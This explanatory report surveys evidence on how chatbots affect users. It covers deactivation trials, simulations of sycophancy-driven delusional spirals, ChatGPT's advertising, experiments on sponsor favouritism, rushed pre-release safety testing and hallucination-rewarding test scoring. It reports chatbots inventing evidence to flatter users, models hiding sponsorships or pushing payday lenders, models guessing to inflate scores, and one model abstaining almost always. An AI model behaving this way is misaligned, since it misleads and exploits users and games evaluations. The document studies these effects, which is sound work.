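Another approach is to change how much people use a product and see whether they are glad of the change. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) summarises a field experiment on social media and smartphones in which researchers paid some people to cut their use and let some limit their own future screen time. The limits test the two-selves idea. People who expect to choose well tomorrow have no reason to restrict tomorrow's choices, so those who accept a limit, and use their phones less because of it, show that they expected to overuse them.

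Allcott and colleagues found that the limits reduced use substantially, and that people underestimate their self-control problems and pay too little attention to how current use forms later habits. Using a model fitted to these results, they estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on the model's assumptions and doesn't apply to chatbots, which people often open to get a job done. *Hooked on your smartphone?*, a summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), adds that participants reported losing less sleep and using their phones less to procrastinate.

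For chatbots, the closest equivalent is a trial that ran from May to July 2026. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, randomly assigned them to either two weeks or one day without AI assistants, and paid them to comply. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

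Those who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations, a small shift that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also met more people in person, and the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they could use AI again. Very few of their earlier conversations had been about relationships, and 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some said they asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from the chatbot.

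Stopping had no significant effect on mood or wider psychological well-being, so whether use had been lowering these people's welfare depends on the measure chosen. Stopping also made no significant difference to how long they worked. The time people had spent with AI each day did not predict how much they gained from stopping, although people who had held an account for longer did gain more.

The trial has weaknesses that most such studies share. Participants knew whether they had stopped using AI, and all had agreed to stop for $40 a week, which excludes the people who value AI most. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though the result was similar after a statistical correction for this. Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so the estimate of 0.10 needs repeating in a larger sample. Because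 the trial removed the whole product, it can't identify which feature was responsible.

The experiment was cheap, however. The researchers paid participants at most about $40,000 in total and did not need OpenAI to run the experiment, so a regulator could commission a similar one.

### Randomising the chatbot over several weeks

To find out what a feature does, researchers have to vary it and keep people using it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that did this, the same Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI trial that had prompted OpenAI's safety researchers to consider suggesting breaks. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal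 or freely chosen topics.

In the trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The trial doesn't show that the time caused any of this, because Fang and colleagues randomised the kind of chatbot and the topic but not the amount of use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user chose to spend nearly 28. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for events during the month. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and therefore talk to the chatbot more.

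The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month, but the season or the holidays might explain either change.

If anything, the randomised part of the trial suggests the opposite. People with the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text. After Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, the voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text users. So a feature that increased use was associated with better results, at least at ordinary levels of use. But the adjustment makes the comparison less reliable. The voice itself made people talk for longer, so a voice user and a text user who both spent six minutes may be quite different people.

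Later trials lasting several weeks have found small or mixed effects. In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking chatbots neither improved nor worsened people's emotional or social health compared with more distant versions, but left people sadder at the prospect of parting and more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Across all participants, 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one. The pattern resembles the two-selves model, in that people want the product more as they enjoy it less, but a month was too short to show whether it leads to harm.

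Moderate warmth had the strongest effect on attachment, and the most intense versions put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that moderate level. If a company tuned its chatbot for attachment, users would probably not find it extreme.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot. The flattered group rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their mood was no different. The effect may be smaller in everyday use because the researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

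Some results are positive. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a well-being app, on students over a semester and counted everyone who was given the app, however little they used it. Loneliness fell among students with and without the app, but it fell faster among those with it, who also reported more positive emotion. Negative emotion did not change. The researchers suspect the app reduced loneliness by prompting students to do things with other people in the real world, such as expressing gratitude.

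Trials like these take so long that the product may have changed before they finish. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, just as OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The findings are better evidence about flattery or warmth in general than about any current chatbot.

### Slow harms and rare ones

Some harms take longer than a month to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people accounted for part of the link. But only 37% answered the second survey, and people chose for themselves whether to use the service. The statistical correction for dropouts can't rule out that they turned to companions because their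 social lives were already getting worse.

Other harms are too rare for a trial to detect. If a chatbot drew one user in 10,000 into a dangerous delusion, a trial of 1,000 people would most likely include no cases, and no ethics board would let researchers try to cause one. An MIT-led study, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), used a simulation instead.

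The simulated user wants to know whether something is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% confident that it is. In each of the conversation's 100 rounds, she voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it honestly. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, making up evidence if necessary.

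The user takes every report as honest and revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing new evidence. Each report in favour of the false view multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Twelve more reports for the false view than against it take her from even odds to about 130 to 1, past the 99% confidence that Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral. If she leans towards the false view by chance, she is more likely to voice it, and voicing it brings more support for it, even though the chatbot has no aim of misleading her.

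The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, spirals almost never happened. With one that flattered in every round, half the conversations ended in a spiral, and flattery in just one round in ten was enough to raise the rate significantly. Two remedies helped without solving the problem:

- A chatbot that could report only true evidence caused fewer spirals, but it could still mislead by choosing which truths to mention.
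- A user who knew that the chatbot might be flattering her was much safer, but still at increased risk when it flattered in 10% to 50% of rounds. Beyond that, the flattery became obvious and the risk fell.

Even with both remedies, the risk was higher than with an impartial chatbot once flattery reached 20% of rounds. So a developer can't rule out this harm by checking that its chatbot's statements are accurate.

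The simulation shows that the mechanism could work but doesn't measure how often it does. Chandra and colleagues argue that real people will be no more robust than their perfect reasoner, but the simulated user has no friends to ask, no other source of information and no way to leave before the hundredth round. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined real cases and found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. We can't tell how much this flattery contributed to the delusions without similar records from people who did not become deluded.

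### Combining the measures in one test

A company can get most of this evidence by extending an A/B test it already runs. It would keep the two groups on their separate versions for several weeks, then ask a random sample of users, some days after a conversation, whether the time was well spent and how the advice turned out. It could offer everyone an optional usage limit and compare how many people in each group set one. It should also measure at least one outcome outside the product, such as whether the user's bill got paid or how often they saw friends, and examine the results separately for people who may be vulnerable.

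Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations with a single survey takes roughly 1,600 people in each group, so a small trial that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. A sample that size is large for a university but easy to reach for a company with hundreds of millions of users. If use rises and the other measures hold steady or improve, the engagement metric is probably tracking user welfare. If use rises while later approval falls, or while more people ask for limits, the company has found the kind of gap described in the two-selves model.

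### Is it paternalism to look past what people choose?

One view is that use is the best evidence about welfare, because users know their own lives. Adults are entitled to spend their evenings as they like, and a researcher who calls their choices mistakes may just be substituting her own values for theirs. Someone who has argued with a friend may want sympathy and gain nothing from a lecture. Most people who tried several chatbots preferred the flattering one, and many ChatGPT users protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

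The usual reply is that the conflict is between two of the user's own choices, not between the user and an expert. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the people who limited their screen time did so voluntarily. The three economists therefore recommend measures that help people act on their long-run preferences. An optional limit does this without taking any choice away. Choosing a limit doesn't prove that it's the right choice, because people sometimes set limits out of guilt and then enjoy breaking them. A choice deserves more weight if the person makes it again after living with the results.

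That reply is weaker for flattery, because the people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues did not ask for protection from it. Two other arguments apply. First, their preference rested partly on a mistake, since they often described the flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair". Second, some of the harm falls on whoever was owed an apology. That harm is an externality, and protecting that person from it isn't paternalism. Researchers could test the first argument by telling people how each version had affected earlier users and then letting them choose again. If most still picked the flattering one, the case for overriding them would have to rest on the harm to others.

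## Testing whether advertising changes the advice a chatbot gives

Advertising gives a chatbot company two incentives that can work against its users. One is to favour the sponsor, for instance by recommending its hotel over a cheaper one. The other is to prolong conversations, or steer them towards things people buy, to create more chances to show ads. A test for one can miss the other, because favouring a sponsor distorts the answer to a question, while steering changes the topic.

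The simplest way to make a model favour a sponsor is to name the sponsor in its written instructions. Even this can affect other answers. *Ads that Talk Back* found in a 2024 evaluation that prompting models to serve ads lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by roughly 2%. A developer could also train the model to favour sponsors. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on "golden" examples of well-placed ads so that it gets better at blending them into its answers. Adding ad clicks to the reward signal would have a similar effect.

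A chatbot can come to steer users towards purchases without anyone telling the model about ads. Suppose that 20% of conversations concern something to buy, and only those earn ad revenue. A new version of the chatbot turns one in fifty of the other conversations towards a purchase, for example by offering to compare secateurs after giving advice on pruning roses. The commercial share rises from 20% to 21.6%, and revenue rises by 8%. A company that used A/B tests to choose the version with the highest revenue would pick the new one. It might also pick a version that favours sponsors, if people click more on an ad for something the answer has just praised.

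### How ChatGPT's ads work

OpenAI published its advertising principles in January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, and began showing ads in the United States on 9 February. Ads appear on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month, but not on more expensive plans or on accounts whose owners say they are under 18 or seem to be. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer daily messages, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'* reports that advertisers can also reach people in the US who haven't logged in, although the age checks OpenAI describes apply to accounts.

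The ad normally appears below the answer, with a label. The system that selects it uses the topic of the conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, information such as past chats. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that this system turns the conversation into search queries to find possible ads, and that a language model also interprets the conversation and suggests ads.

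Eligible ads then compete in what OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. OpenAI doesn't give the formula there, but auctions of this kind usually multiply each bid by a relevance score and charge the winner just enough to stay ahead. Suppose someone asks for recipes. A meal-kit company bids $3 a click with a relevance score of 0.8, and a car maker bids $5 with a score of 0.4. The meal-kit company wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays $2.50 a click, because 2.50 × 0.8 = 2.0. Advertisers can pay by the view instead, or ask the system to look for people likely to buy.

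OpenAI says it keeps ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. In October, it said its checks also help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

The ad system runs separately from the one that writes the answers, so a slow ad doesn't delay a reply. According to OpenAI, ads don't influence the answers, but the conversation helps determine which ad appears. Steering conversations could therefore be profitable even if no sponsor ever influenced an answer.

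#### Growth and targets

The Next Web (2026) reported that ad revenue was running at $100 million a year by April. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the rate at $1 billion at the end of August. It rose from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That rate may not last beyond the holidays. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* said ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, and says there were 20,000 advertisers in late August.

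*OpenAI launches Ads Manager for ChatGPT* (2026), citing the magazine Inc., reports that OpenAI was aiming for $2.5 billion of ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. The rates above imply that revenue for 2026 will be no more than about $1.3 billion. With 1.2 billion people using ChatGPT each week, the December rate comes to $2.50 per user per year, and $100 billion would be $83. OpenAI could close some of that gap by adding users, countries and places to show ads. The rest would have to come from earning more per user, and that is where OpenAI would be most tempted to change the conversations themselves.

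### What models do when told to serve a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do when their instructions set a sponsor's interest against the user's. The researchers drew on advertising regulation and norms of conversation from linguistics, such as being truthful, being relevant and saying no more than the other person needs. Their tests cover seven ways of breaking those norms. In the first five tests, the model helps someone book a flight and has information about a sponsored flight that costs nearly twice as much as the alternative. The rates below are from the April version of the paper, which the researchers revised in August.

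| What the model might do | How often it happened |
|---|---|
| Recommend the dearer, sponsored flight | Grok 4.1 Fast 83% |
| Bring up the sponsored flight when the user has asked to book another | Grok 4.1 Fast 100%, GPT-5.1 up to 94% |
| Describe the sponsored flight more favourably, once it has come up | Grok 4.1 Fast about 95%, Claude 4.5 Opus 0% to 4% |
| Leave out the price | average of 21% across models |
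| Leave out that the flight is sponsored | average of 65% across models |
| Promote a paid study service alongside a maths solution | Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, Gemini 3 Pro 39%, Claude 4.5 Opus 25%, GPT-5.1 0% |
| Suggest a payday lender to someone in financial trouble | nine of ten models over 60%, Claude 4.5 Opus 0% to 1% |

Wu and colleagues tested 23 models on the first question and ten on the last two. The models favoured sponsors through what they mentioned, praised or left out. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so fact-checking the answers would not have exposed the bias. No model did well throughout. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the lender, but when it brought up a sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

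The payday loan result is the most troubling because most models suggested the lenders even though they were instructed to promote them only when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". These models either misjudged the user's interest or gave more weight to the promotion than to the condition.

#### The user's wealth and the company's commission

The researchers also varied the user's occupation and circumstances to suggest wealth or hardship. Models generally recommended the expensive flight more often to users who seemed well off. Only 8 of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time to users who seemed poor. Letting a model reason before it answered raised the rate for wealthier users by an average of 17.5 percentage points, but had no clear average effect for poorer ones.

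To see what drove the recommendations, Wu and colleagues varied the sponsor's commission and the user's wealth and fitted this formula:

Log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (ordinary price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

Here α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is its sensitivity to the user's cost, and γ is its sensitivity to the company's commission. Most models had a fairly high α and responded to the user's cost. They responded less consistently to the commission, though a model that nearly always recommends the sponsor has little room to do so more often. So capping commissions might not change the advice much if the instruction to promote the sponsor stayed in place.

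#### Changing the instructions

Telling the model whose interests to serve usually changed how often it recommended the sponsored flight, but rewording the instructions without changing their meaning made no significant difference. Most models recommended the flight least when told to act only for the customer, more when told to weigh the customer's and the company's interests equally, and most when told to act only for the company. Even under the customer-only instruction, many models still recommended it to some customers, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. A regulator therefore has to test what a chatbot recommends, because a well-worded instruction doesn't prove that it puts customers first.

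Users can protect themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on ten open models and two from OpenAI, adding a short request from the user. The most effective request cut the average rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open models, and to zero in OpenAI's. But such a request only helps people who think to make it, and users who don't know that a flight is sponsored have little reason to.

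These experiments measure how a model behaves when someone instructs it to serve a sponsor. They don't measure how often ChatGPT favours its advertisers, and OpenAI says it keeps advertising out of the answers. The results apply more directly to businesses, such as travel sites, that include their commercial partners in a chatbot's instructions. Wu and colleagues argue that such sites, and not only the companies that supply the models, should be accountable for how their chatbots behave.

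### Testing OpenAI's pledges

OpenAI states in its principles that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". OpenAI could keep ads out of the model's instructions and still break the first pledge, because ad revenue could influence how it trains the model or which version it releases.

| What to check | Data that would support the pledge | Data that would refute it |
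|---|---|---|
| Instructions | logs showing that the answering model receives nothing about advertisers | sponsors or sales goals in its instructions |
| Training | a complete list of reward signals, with no ad results among them | a reward for ad clicks, purchases or revenue |
| Release decisions | tests in which OpenAI rejected a version that earned more from ads because its answers were worse | ad revenue among the measures that decide a release |
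| Time spent | team goals and release criteria that leave out minutes and messages | a target or reward for longer conversations |

Most of these records are inside OpenAI, so outsiders need its consent or a legal right to see them. The company has published much weaker evidence. Its head of monetisation, Asad Awan, said in May that paid placements don't affect how ChatGPT's core model operates, according to Quartz (2026). In March, OpenAI reported that ads had had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. It gave no figures, and measuring trust can't establish whether the answers changed, because people might go on trusting a chatbot that favours sponsors if they can't tell that it does.

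#### Tests that outsiders can run

Researchers could check for favouritism without OpenAI's help. They could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a brand starts advertising, and see whether it recommends similar brands that don't advertise any more or less often over the same period. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of answers that recommend the brand would take about 3,800 answers from each period, and more once the comparison brands are included. A rise wouldn't prove that OpenAI had favoured the brand, because a brand may start advertising just as it launches a product that reviewers praise. OpenAI could rule out that explanation by delaying some new campaigns at random.

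Comparing accounts that have ads with accounts that have turned them off could give false reassurance, although it looks simpler. If both use the same model, any training OpenAI had done to raise ad revenue would bias the answers equally in both.

Testing for steering needs different questions, unrelated to shopping. Researchers could put them to each new version of ChatGPT and count how often the answers mention a product or offer to find one. A steady rise would be a warning sign, though users may sometimes want the suggestion. EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* reports OpenAI's figure that 20% of weekly users show "commercial intent". If that share grew after a change to the model, while the mix of users stayed the same, it would be worth checking whether ChatGPT had brought up shopping itself.

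The pledge about answers also does not cover a growing part of the product. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an ad chat with an agent that a business sponsors. Such an agent may well have instructions to promote the business, which is the situation Wu and colleagues tested. Even if OpenAI labels the agent clearly, people may trust it because they trust ChatGPT's own answers.

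#### Time spent and return visits

OpenAI could keep its pledge on time spent and still pursue engagement, because the pledge doesn't cover how often people come back. The October 2025 memo's goal of increasing daily active users predates the pledge and doesn't contradict it, but more daily users mean more chances to show ads. A pledge that also covered return visits would be a better safeguard.

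Advertising may add less pressure to prolong conversations than critics fear. In most campaigns, advertisers pay for clicks or results, not for attention. And if OpenAI's filters keep ads out of sensitive conversations, a long conversation about loneliness uses computing power without earning any ad revenue. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions whether ChatGPT can reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of highly personal questions. Outsiders can test this by holding scripted conversations about grief, debt or illness and counting the ads that appear.

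### Advertising as a way to pay for free access

The case for advertising is that somebody has to pay for the free version. OpenAI says ads help fund a service used by more than a billion people a week, and let it offer better models and higher usage limits than it otherwise could. Many of those people can't afford a subscription. An ad can also be useful, for example by telling someone planning a renovation about a local firm they hadn't heard of. A labelled ad below an answer is much less intrusive than a hidden recommendation, and a ban on ads would remove both, along with the revenue from them. A tax on advertising would involve a similar trade-off.

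Wu and colleagues reply that an ad-funded chatbot may be substantially less useful than one without ads, so counting the people who have access overstates the benefit. The people left with the less useful chatbot would also be those who can't pay to avoid ads. This is a strong argument against chatbots that mix sponsors into their advice, but a weaker one against ChatGPT as OpenAI describes it. The tests above would establish whether that description is accurate.

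Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026, saying it would keep Claude free of ads because ads would give the company a reason to maximise engagement. Forgoing ads costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from enterprises and has no free service of ChatGPT's size to fund. The commitment is company policy, so Anthropic could reverse it if its finances changed.

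OpenAI's opt-out, which lets free users avoid ads by accepting fewer messages, could help to measure how much users mind ads. The company knows how many free users have chosen it. If it varied the number of messages they give up, it could estimate how much people value avoiding ads. That estimate would include the annoyance of seeing ads, but not the harm from biased advice that users hadn't noticed.

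## Finding where speed and cost targets displace checking

Advertising may change what a chatbot recommends, whereas targets for speed and cost are more likely to remove a check, such as a week of safety testing or a doctor's second look at a refused claim. Checks are easy to cut because they take time and money now, while the errors they would have caught appear later and often harm someone else. An investigator can look for missing checks in how a company releases its models, how it scores their answers, and how organisations use automated predictions to make decisions about people.

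### Time for testing before release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for safety. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work.

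OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process, and that it was confident in its methods. This is possible, since time is only a proxy for thoroughness. Suppose testers have a 2% chance each day of finding a particular fault. They would have a 10% chance of finding it within five days, 35% within three weeks and 97% within six months. If automation let them do ten days' work in one, they would have a 64% chance within five days. To match six months of testing in five days, they would have to work 36 times as fast.

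METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, had three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 model before its release that April, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as calling this "a relatively short time". METR added that it had used only simple supporting software and that more effort would probably have improved the model's performance. Hurried testing tends to understate what a model can do, which makes the model look safer than it is.

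However, METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) later called its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 "a big step forward". OpenAI had answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

Other developers published their safety findings weeks after releasing their models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and its first safety document for the model on 16 April. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and its safety document on 20 August. Google said the March release was experimental, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders couldn't check the results before people began using the models, though the late reports don't prove that the testing was late.

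In October 2026, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned from OpenAI, writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He had helped draft its framework for managing severe risks and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that releasing systems and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures". But he also said that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

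OpenAI told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had recently delayed a model over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). One delay shows that the company can slow down, but not that it does so whenever it should. An investigator could test both claims by asking for:

- the date on which managers set the launch date, and the dates on which testers received the model and reported their results
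- the version that testers examined and any later changes to it, since the Financial Times reported that OpenAI often tested earlier versions than the one it released (OpenAI called them basically identical)
- the tests that staff had planned, with any that they shortened or dropped
- the papers that went to the company's internal reviewers, such as the Safety Advisory Group that OpenAI says reviewed the results for o3
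- every launch that the company postponed because of a test result, and for how long.

If managers fixed the launch date before testing began and no test result has ever moved it, the tests probably have little influence on the release, though they may improve the safety report. A rival's approaching launch may explain the hurry, but it doesn't improve the testing.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

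Tests can also discourage a model from checking its own answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that chatbots keep producing hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence, partly because most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero, so guessing is the better choice whenever it has any chance of being right.

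Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each can reliably answer 60 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that always guesses gets about 64 right and 36 wrong. The model that answers "I don't know" instead of guessing gets 60 right and none wrong, but it ranks second when only correct answers count. If the test deducted one point for each error, the guesser would score about 28 and the other model 60.

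The penalty can be set to match any level of confidence. Let p be the chance that an answer is right and L the number of points that an error costs. Answering then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Answering pays when p is greater than L/(1 + L). So to make it pay only above a chosen confidence t, the test should charge:

L = t/(1 − t)

A penalty of just over one-ninth of a point is enough to make a 10% guess a losing bet. Higher thresholds need much larger penalties:

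| Answer only if more than | Cost of an error | Average score for a 10% guess | Average score for an answer 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% sure | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 50% sure | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 75% sure | 3 | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 80% sure | 4 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 90% sure | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. The later version in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), uses 3 and points out that the right threshold depends on the use, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

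#### Why a company might reject a model that makes fewer errors

Developers use test scores to help choose between training methods and model versions, so a scoring rule can influence a model that never trained on the test. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, but Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini has a slightly higher accuracy score.

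The researchers also tried a simple remedy on four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise it said it didn't know. This reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy, so a team that watched only accuracy would have rejected it. When they stated the scoring rule in each question and scored the answers by it, the models did better with the remedy than without it at every penalty tested. Another commercial drawback is that the company has to run the model three times for each question instead of once.

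More abstention isn't always better. *FinCutBench* (2026) tests how recent a model's financial knowledge is. When GPT-6 Astra had to choose one of four answers to questions about January to September 2026, it got 53.8% right. When it could say "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time, and 98.4% of the answers it did give were right. Its accuracy over all the questions fell to 3.5%, so its caution would greatly lower its score under ordinary scoring. But it also withheld many right answers. By the formula above, the cautious version scores higher only if each error loses more than about 1.1 points, so a user with a casual question might prefer a guess.

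A new scoring rule won't necessarily teach models when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues found that models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better never answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites one other study in which abstention hardly changed with the stated penalty, and another in which training with an option to abstain led a model to abstain every time.

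#### Which tests have changed

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. The researchers argued that adding a few specialist tests for hallucination would not be enough, and that the instructions for established tests should state a penalty for errors.

So far, most of the change has come through new tests. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers compared with abstaining. The firm added it to its overall ranking of models in January 2026, which gives it more influence than a specialist test that few people look at. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts four points for each error when it tests products that answer questions from a company's documents. It doesn't tell the products about the penalty, in order to measure their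 normal behaviour. But MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, four older tests that are still widely used, give no credit for abstaining, according to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026).

Three of the four researchers who argue that test scoring encourages models to guess worked at OpenAI, and they attribute much of the hallucination problem to tests that the whole field uses. Developers can still penalise errors in their own training, whatever the public tests reward. The argument shows that there is an incentive to guess, but not how much of the hallucination in current chatbots it causes. To measure that, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

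An investigator should ask how wrong answers and abstentions were each scored in training, and whether the company's release reports show errors and abstentions separately. The most useful record would show any change that reduced errors but that the company rejected because it lowered accuracy or raised computing costs.

### naviHealth and the predicted length of stay

When an organisation uses predictions to make decisions about people, staff targets can turn those predictions into limits. The best-documented case concerns older Americans on Medicare Advantage plans who needed nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. Under these plans, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for people over 65. The government pays the insurer a largely fixed amount for each member, so every extra day in a nursing facility reduces the insurer's profit.

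naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, managed this care for UnitedHealth and other insurers. Its nH Predict software compared a patient with records of about 6 million earlier patients and estimated how long the patient would need care. In a 2023 investigation for the health news site STAT, *Denied by AI*, Casey Ross and Bob Herman described how one insurer, Security Health Plan, treated Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The software predicted that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her notes said that she was in severe pain and couldn't dress herself or use the toilet alone. More than a year later, a judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that it owed her for over three weeks of care.

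#### The target for staff

Later that year, Ross and Herman obtained internal documents showing that naviHealth had told its case managers to keep stays within 3% of the software's prediction, and had narrowed this to 1% for 2023. Former employees said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target.

On a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. Patients of the same age with the same diagnosis recover at very different speeds, so no prediction could be that accurate for each patient. Even if managers applied the target to the average of a caseload, the case manager would have to offset each patient who stayed longer than predicted with others who left early. The target also hid the software's mistakes, because a stay that ended on the predicted day looked like a correct prediction even if the patient had needed another week.

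UnitedHealth says that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions but is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms. This may accurately describe the formal procedure, but a case manager who could lose her job for departing from the guide has a strong reason to treat it as a rule.

*Refusal of Recovery*, a 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate investigations subcommittee, found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The rate rose while the company was automating more of its reviews. These figures don't isolate the effect of nH Predict, which mainly influenced how long care lasted once it had begun.

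#### Appeals and the lawsuit

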